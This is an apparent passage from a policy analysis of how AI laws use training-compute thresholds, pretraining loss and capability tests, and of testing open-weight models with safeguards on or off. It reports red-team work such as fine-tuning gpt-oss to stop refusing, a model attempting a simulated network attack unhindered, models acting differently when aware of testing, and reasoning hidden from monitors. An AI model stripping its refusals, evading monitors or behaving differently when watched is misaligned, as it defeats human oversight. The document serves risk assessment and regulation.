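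Reward models, the separate models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, are a smaller omission. The quality of their scores affects what the trained model learns, and a developer may generate and grade millions of answers to build a reward model. None of the omissions so far depends on whether the developer publishes its model's weights, though open-weight teacher models make distillation easier for outsiders.

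Neither law counts the computation a model uses when it runs, though its effects can be large. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated computer network called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that no model completed the task until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. For a model with 37 billion active weights, processing that many tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of what DeepSeek-V3's training took. Software tools can also make a model more capable without changing its training compute. Claude Code, for example, makes Anthropic's Claude models much better at programming by letting them work with files and other programs.

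A provider of hosted models can limit how much computation each customer uses. Once a model's weights are public, users set their own limits, and its training compute does not indicate how much computation they will use.

### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Many companies start from an open-weight model and train it further. If only the extra training counts, almost none of them will reach a threshold. If the original developer's training counts as well, a small change to the model could bring a company under a frontier AI law.

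Curl reads California's statute as probably counting the compute used for both the original training and any later fine-tuning. Under that reading, Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively, might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service if the total passed 10^26 operations. Airbnb might not know it had passed the threshold, because Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen. But a rule that ignored the original training would let companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, offer near-frontier models with little oversight.

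The statute's definition of a frontier developer somewhat supports the narrower reading, because it refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Airbnb did not use the computing power that trained Qwen. But the definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for later modifications as well as for the original training run. The law could therefore treat a fine-tuned model as a frontier model without treating the company that fine-tuned it as a frontier developer.

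Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out the original figure and the original model is in the EU AI Act's top tier, it can instead use a third of that tier's 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

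This spares Airbnb and most other companies that adapt models for their own products. It can also spare modifications that make a model much more capable. DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its own base model. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a fifth of the compute used for the original pretraining, and it raised the model's score on a demanding mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent. Another company doing the same work on DeepSeek's published weights would have stayed below the one-third threshold.

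The allowance also grows with the size of the original model. A company can normally add 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 10^26 without becoming its provider, but a rival that trains a new model from scratch with 2 × 10^25 must meet the full set of EU duties. The original provider remains responsible for the base model, so the modified model starts with some safety work behind it, but that provider's tests cannot cover abilities that another company adds later. The one-third rule therefore favours building on published weights over pretraining, especially when the base model is very large.

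### What the European threshold can catch below 10^25

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission but can argue that the model does not pose that risk. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold for the top tier, based on criteria that include its number of weights, benchmark performance and number of business users. It could designate DeepSeek-V3, for example, which was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

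Designation can cover a model however it was trained, but only if officials notice the model and decide to act. A developer cannot be sure in advance whether they will. For an open-weight model, a decision after release may also come too late to affect copies already downloaded.

CSIS describes a weaker approach in an abandoned draft of California's SB 53, which would have required the state's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk. The attorney general could not have extended the rules to those developers without a new law. The enacted version's opening findings state that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may become dangerous, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

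Governor Gavin Newsom had made the same objection when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. A year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold but much lighter duties.

### How many models are above the thresholds?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also expected the number of models added each year to grow. A law with a fixed threshold would then gradually expand from covering a few leading developers to covering much of the industry. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators must either prepare for many models or raise the threshold over time.

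The count for 2026 was far smaller. According to CSIS, Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Kumar and Manning had cited about 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025. The number of models that have passed a fixed threshold cannot fall, so the two lists must differ in what they include or how they estimate compute. Many developers no longer publish the numbers used in the formula, so outsiders have to infer them from the size of a data centre or the price of a product.

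On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published better evidence about his company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article mainly about pretraining loss as a possible limit on AI development. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

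"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. If one of them did, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer under California law and must publish a safety framework. But the law's other main duties apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic would not need a transparency report for a Claude model below it, or have to report a critical safety incident involving that model, though the law encourages incident reports. If no Anthropic model has passed the threshold and none in training will, the law's duties for frontier developers do not apply to the company at all. New York and Illinois use the same trigger, so this gap would exist in all three states.

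Anthropic is only one company, and it publishes safety reports on its models regardless of the thresholds. But the figure shows that 10^26 operations no longer marks the lower edge of the frontier. Any Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is in the EU's top tier but below the American thresholds.

Improvements in training methods widen the gap each year. In Nesov's rough example, if Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods developed since then make training three times as efficient, a new model could match it with about 10^26. The operation count for Fable 5 and the efficiency gain are both guesses. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations now would fall to the American threshold after one year and near the European one after three. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies train models above both thresholds, and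 the law could then cover more models while still missing a growing share of the dangerous ones.

The argument over where to set the threshold has reached Congress. A bill that Anthropic drafted would set it at 10^25 FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, replied that the bill would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that the costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller ones.

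Kumar and Manning's forecast supports Sacks on how many models such a rule would eventually cover. Kaplan's disclosure, four days after those remarks, undermines the idea that a frontier model needs anything like 10^27 FLOP. Some of Anthropic's frontier models were less than ten times above the proposed line. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would catch more of the models that matter but also more of the small companies Sacks wants to spare, a trade-off that no single compute figure can avoid.

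### Why legislators still use compute

A compute threshold is easier to apply than a threshold based on danger would be. A developer has to reserve chips before it starts a large run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use and can prepare for its duties. An auditor can check the total afterwards from the developer's records, and the unit is the same for every company. Testers usually can't measure capabilities until the model exists, and their results depend on how much effort they put in, as AISI's 30-million-token budget shows.

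A high threshold also automatically exempts small developers. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, while a run of 10^25 would cost about $14 million. Very few start-ups can afford the larger run, though a well-funded one could afford the smaller.

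*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter. It argues that a threshold should identify models that deserve a closer look, which could mean requiring developers to notify a regulator and then run evaluations. The results should then determine which precautions are appropriate. It matters little if such a filter includes some harmless models. Epoch AI's essay accepts much of this argument, since the most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest training budgets.

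Kaplan's comments weaken the defence in two ways. If several frontier models fall below 10^26, a filter at that level misses models it was meant to catch, and nobody has to run the later evaluations that could correct the mistake. His remark about overestimates also shows that compute is much easier to verify from inside a company than from outside. A regulator with access to the records can determine how much compute was used, but a rival, a journalist or a company that downloads the weights often cannot.

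California's review process still favours compute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that they still apply to the frontier. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute total does well on the first two criteria. Developers would struggle to predict before training whether officials would designate their models, even if designation identified dangerous models more accurately.

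### Proposed repairs

One proposal would tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, instead of a rapidly rising number. This would protect companies behind the frontier from a rule not meant for them. However, a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they rarely disclose. The threshold would also rise as the largest runs grew, so a model could drop out of coverage without becoming less dangerous. Efficient training recipes would keep their advantage, because the rule would still count only operations.

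Others would count more of the computation. Curl suggests that, for distilled models, California may need to add the teacher's training compute to the student's. But a developer that distills a rival's hosted model usually cannot find out the teacher's total. The rule could also cover too much, since a small student with limited capabilities would inherit the full total of a very large teacher. For modified open-weight models, Curl proposes counting the original training but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google but not Airbnb.

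Regulators could set a separate compute limit for reinforcement learning. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* considers the concern that better use of computation after training could weaken such limits. By the estimates above, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, over six times MIRI's post-training limit. MIRI's limits suit a halt and would be far too low for an ordinary disclosure law, but a legislature could set a higher threshold for post-training. This would remove some of the advantage that current counting rules give to intensive post-training.

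A broader alternative is to count everything a company does to improve its models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for laws or voluntary agreements that would limit such work. They would rather count too much than too little, to stop companies from avoiding the limits by relabelling their activities. If a company-wide total triggered safety duties, companies would find it harder to hide a large effort by dividing it among teacher models, reward models and synthetic data. The duties would fall mainly on companies with large research programmes, and a small company that distilled a competitor's model would still have a low total.

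Some duties could apply without a threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would end the advantage of staying just below 10^26, but it would also cover small developers that the current law deliberately leaves out.

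The Epoch AI essay recommends combining compute with other evidence, such as benchmarks and expert tests, or regulating companies and particular applications instead of individual models. Combining them helps only if the other evidence is enough on its own to bring a model under the law. If a law requires tests only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, better tests won't help it catch a distilled model trained with 3 × 10^24. The EU's designation power lets regulators cover such a model, but only if someone has tested it voluntarily.

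## Which training methods does a capability measure favour?

A law could ignore training compute and measure what the finished model can do. Developers of equally capable models would then have the same duties, however much compute they used. The idea is more attractive now that some frontier models take less than 10^26 operations to train. But nobody can measure capability in general, so a regulator has to choose a particular test, and each training method improves some scores more than others. A measure favours a training method if models trained that way score lower than equally dangerous models trained differently, because they then stay outside the rule for longer.

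### Pretraining loss and perplexity

One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. In Kaplan's summary of the plan, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. These limits on development would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same perplexity figure to trigger safety duties, and the measure would favour the same training methods in either case.

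A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To find its loss, a tester runs the model over text that it did not see in training and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually followed:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ is that of the second, and n is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^L, so either number can be calculated from the other. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that the "log-perplexity" in OpenAI's chart is the loss.

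Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

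Pretraining loss measures how well the base model predicts text, before reinforcement learning. It reflects every improvement in pretraining, including those that save compute. A sparse model that predicts text as well as a dense one gets the same score, so sparse designs lose the advantage they have under a compute threshold.

### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki published the loss of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives values of about 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. The equivalent perplexity fell from about 2.5 for GPT-4o to 2.1 for the unreleased model.

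Most of the fall in pretraining loss was recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes a fit of two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and 11 months at the later one.

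The reason for the change is disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

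He also raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. If a tokenizer cuts a passage into 100 tokens and the model's loss is 0.9 per token, the total loss is 90. A tokenizer that cuts the same passage into 80 longer tokens would give a loss of 1.125 per token for the same quality of prediction. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, if everyone agrees to do so.

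Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but these figures don't show which model predicts better. A loss limit that applied to every company would require testing all models on the same text. That text would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it unusually well.

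Loss and capability tests also disagree about when AI progress sped up, which is a bigger problem for a legal measure. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. In 2026, loss improved much faster, but growth in the index did not speed up to match. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have offered the hypothesis that the two measures diverge because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

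### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. As evidence, he paired OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The original index is based on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed at Epoch AI, with funding from Google DeepMind, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The paper's own estimates, on a different scale, rank the four models below in the same order.

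| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

Ho and colleagues' estimates for o1 and o3 cover versions set to reason at length. They found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the step from GPT-4o to o1 equalled 11 months of frontier progress, with no visible change in loss. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

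A loss limit favours developers who get more of their capability from reinforcement learning. It would probably favour some distillation too, because fine-tuning a base model on a stronger model's worked solutions doesn't change the base model's pretraining loss. A company that improves a downloaded open-weight model in this way has done no pretraining, so whoever writes the rule would have to decide whether the original developer's loss counts.

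Kaplan also objects that developers could easily distort the measure, and 机器之心 lists several methods he describes. Developers normally make ever smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and a company could change that schedule to keep the loss higher. It could also add other training goals alongside prediction, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. Or it could switch to text diffusion, which refines many tokens together and whose goal is not next-token prediction. These changes need not make the product worse after reinforcement learning, and customers do not pay for low loss. To look weak on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse model or misreport its results, which auditors have a better chance of detecting. The German banks had a similar incentive when their own default estimates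 set their capital requirements.

These methods would matter most if the limit were strict, because a company that is only tracking its own progress gains nothing by making its measurements less accurate.

### Would a limit on loss make models safer?

The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would shift effort to reinforcement learning. Laboratories could apply very intensive reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models, or even move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage under another name. Lorica (2026) reports a related warning from Anthropic in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that laboratories held at the limit could use the time to find better training methods.

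Kaplan thinks this shift would be dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring). If one rewards the wrong thing, intensive training strengthens the resulting bad behaviour. He also published results from automated alignment audits of four models that went through later training at around the same time. The scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. They fell as the base model became stronger.

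That is weak evidence for a rule, because it covers only four models, all from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour during the audit. Kaplan calls the result preliminary.

OpenAI's opposite concern, that stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor, is also plausible. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading the reasoning they write out. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Kaplan accepts this but replies that stronger pretraining also produces better monitoring models. No published comparison of the two risks settles whether a cap on pretraining makes models safer overall.

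Pachocki also argues that the measure summarises broad ability in a single number and does not reach a ceiling as a benchmark does. He adds that it may give warning of abilities nobody has yet thought to test, and that developers can apply it before reinforcement learning begins. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the publication and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

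The effect of a cap on loss depends largely on how far reinforcement learning can improve a fixed base model. Pachocki thinks the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from prediction, and Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge which later training lets the model use. If they are right, a cap on loss would eventually limit every training recipe. The table shows that any such ceiling was at least 22 index points above GPT-4o, more than twice the gap between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

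### How much computation should a test allow?

Testing the finished model captures the effects of reinforcement learning, but the result depends on how long the tester lets the model work. Reinforcement learning has made models better at reasoning at length, checking their work and trying again, and a short test leaves little time for this.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AISI, reports tests of models with progressively larger token budgets. Its main measure was the 80 percent time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model has an 80 percent chance of success. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon on narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14, with no change to the weights. A law covering every model with a horizon above four hours would therefore include these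 models if they were tested with the larger budget, but not with the smaller one.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. The trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget, so a fixed small budget understates both the level of capability and the speed of progress. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the extended intrusions that are most important for a cyber rule to cover.

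The effect varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and reused AISI's cyber results. The models could submit answers repeatedly, but in only one of the test's two versions did they learn whether each answer was correct. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets in advanced mathematics and on command-line tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

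According to AISI, more computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The benefit may therefore depend on which danger is tested. In the cyber tasks, a model found out when it had succeeded, which is fairly realistic because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked. Someone developing a biological weapon would get slower and less reliable feedback, so a large token budget might help less.

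Computation at the time of use also can't replace training indefinitely. MIRI estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much computation in use to reach the same performance, and that returns diminish as the budget grows. A model that needs 50 million tokens for a task is therefore more expensive to misuse than one that needs 2 million. But at an assumed $5 per million tokens, 50 million tokens cost only $250, which would not deter a serious attacker.

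Costs add up faster for the tester. The cyber set has 71 tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues report five attempts at each. At the same assumed price, the full test would cost at most about $4,400 with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and $89,000 with 50 million. A government institute or a large laboratory can afford that for every important model, but a small developer might have to choose between a cheap test that misses some capabilities and an expensive one that brings it under the law.

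McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve across budgets and stating the test conditions. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that increasing them no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. A law could require testing up to that budget. A lower fixed budget would be easier to administer but would favour models that keep improving with more tokens.

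### Can developers know in advance whether a rule covers them?

A capability trigger is less predictable than a compute threshold, especially for models close to the trigger point. Developers of such models must pay for tests just to find out whether they have any duties. If the benchmark is classified, like the one behind the US executive order, they may not be able to run the official test themselves.

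Pretraining loss works better here because a developer can measure it partway through development and, as Kaplan notes, use it to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. But the forecast leaves out much of the final capability of a model whose training relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

A model can also cross a capability threshold after release, with its weights unchanged, when users learn to give it more tokens or better tools. A hosted provider could then tighten its limits while it meets its new duties, but an open-weight developer would take on the duties with no control over the copies already in use. One remedy is to test open-weight models before release with a budget well above current practice, to allow for later improvements. This would burden open developers more, but the extra burden would be related to risk.

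### Composite indices and regular revision

A composite index reduces dependence on any single test. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is a function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. With α equal to 1, a model whose capability matches the difficulty scores 50 percent, a model one unit above it scores 73 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent. The method estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks.

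Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully describes a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests the use of images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. An index of general ability could therefore underrate a model that specialises in hacking. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index, because splitting one benchmark into two doubles its weight. An index made up mostly of mathematics and programming would bring more models trained heavily with reinforcement learning under the law, since automatic scoring works well in those subjects. Adding tests of factual knowledge would bring in more large pretrained models.

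Benchmark coverage is also uneven. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Testers focus on well-known models, so an obscure open-weight model might have no usable score until a regulator paid for the tests.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding an index of the finished model's capability, tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. How a rule combines such measures can matter as much as which ones it uses. With a loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 140, a rule that applied when a model passed either limit would cover GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, but one that applied only when a model passed both would cover none of them.

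Even a well-chosen set of tests needs regular revision. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track for the role policymakers expected of them. AISI earlier estimated, at its smaller budget, that cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate they grow almost sixfold in a year, so a test that was hard enough when a legislature adopted it could be too easy to separate the leading models by the next annual review. The danger level set in law could stay the same, but officials would need the power to replace the tasks and raise the token budget without waiting for a new statute.

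## Should a model be tested with its safeguards on or off?

A capability score depends on the version of the model tested, as well as on the tasks and the token budget. Testers can examine a hosted model as a whole product, because every customer has to go through its filters and account checks. Testing the published version of an open-weight model shows how it behaves for people who don't modify it, but not what it could do if a hostile user modified it.

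According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Muse Spark was probably "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. With them, Meta considered the risk acceptable for release in Meta AI, its hosted assistant. Some of those safeguards run on Meta's servers, so that conclusion would not apply to a downloaded copy of the same weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the October 2026 release of a later version's weights. That version needs its own assessment. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary for security and performance reasons.

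### Three ways to test the same model

Testers can examine a model as released, with its safeguards on. They can remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them. Or they can estimate the added risk, which is how much more an attacker could do with the new model than with models already available.

Suppose a hosted model and an open-weight model have the same underlying abilities, and a tester gives each 100 tasks that would help an attacker. Without safeguards, each completes 60. As released, the open-weight model completes 2 and the hosted model completes 6, because the open-weight developer trained its model to refuse more strictly. A determined attacker can get past some of the hosted model's safeguards and get it to complete 15. The best open-weight model already available completes 50 without its safeguards.

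| Protocol | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Who passes if the limit is 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6 | 2 | Only the open-weight model |
| Safeguards removed | 60 | 60 | Neither |
| Added risk | 0 | 10 | Only the hosted model |

The hosted model adds nothing because an attacker can complete 15 tasks with it but 50 with the existing open model. The new open model adds 10 because it raises that total from 50 to 60.

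Testing as released gives the open model credit for refusals that a hostile user can remove. Testing without safeguards penalises the hosted model for abilities that its customers mostly cannot reach, although it does show what a thief who stole the weights would get. Measuring added risk comes closest to isolating the effect of the release itself, but the result depends on what other companies have already released. If a rival had just published an open model that completes 58 tasks, the new one would add only 2 and would pass without any change. This favours companies that follow close behind over the first to reach a new level. It would also allow eight releases in a row to add 5 tasks each and pass, together raising the best open model from 50 tasks to 90.

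### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used all three protocols before it published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that testing for an open release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the larger model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

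In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a finished model but could not build a similar one from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release these versions.

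On one test of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20 percent, and the modified model scored higher. A tester who examined only the released version would have recorded no ability. The modified model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored lower than o3, a hosted OpenAI model below the High level, on three of the company's four biology tests, and one point higher on the fourth. On a set of outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

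Removing refusals had no effect on gpt-oss's cybersecurity results, because the model had never refused the tasks. Extra training raised its scores only slightly, and no version scored higher than o3.

To assess added risk, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that on most of the biology tests, another model already scored at or near its level. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They had not given the other models the same hostile training, so those models' worst case was probably higher than their scores, which would make the added risk of gpt-oss even smaller. But the team had limited training data and simple software tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also warn that risk could rise gradually over many releases, and recommend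 that developers consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

Few open-weight developers could repeat this exercise. Simulating an attacker with a million dollars can cost about that much, and OpenAI also had its own training system and specialist staff. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). If a law required them, the cost would fall hardest on small open-weight developers. That burden would reflect a real difference in what attackers can do with open-weight models, but a public testing body could take on part of it.

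Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI assessed gpt-oss against a changing baseline, under its own internal framework and without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

### What government testers switched off

Government testers have used different settings for different tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through APIs. In the capability tests, the leading American models had their filters disabled, but every model kept its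 trained refusals. In the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models with the filters that the public encounters, and GLM-5.2 with nothing added, as someone running it at home would have it.

The capability test ExploitBench measures how powerful an attack a model can build from a known flaw in browser software. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 38 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. These scores compare the models' abilities, not the risk each release poses to the public, because ordinary customers cannot use the American models with the filters off. In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

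CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without its trained refusals, and it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The UK's AISI acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it made no special effort to draw out the full abilities of the open models it tested. Both governments therefore tested open models less severely than OpenAI tested gpt-oss. If gpt-oss is a guide, this matters more for biology than for hacking, where refusals hid almost none of the model's ability.

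AISI and CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. On "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A developer can still change its plans after a test at this stage, but neither agency had set a score above which the weights should stay private. Moonshot has since published them, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

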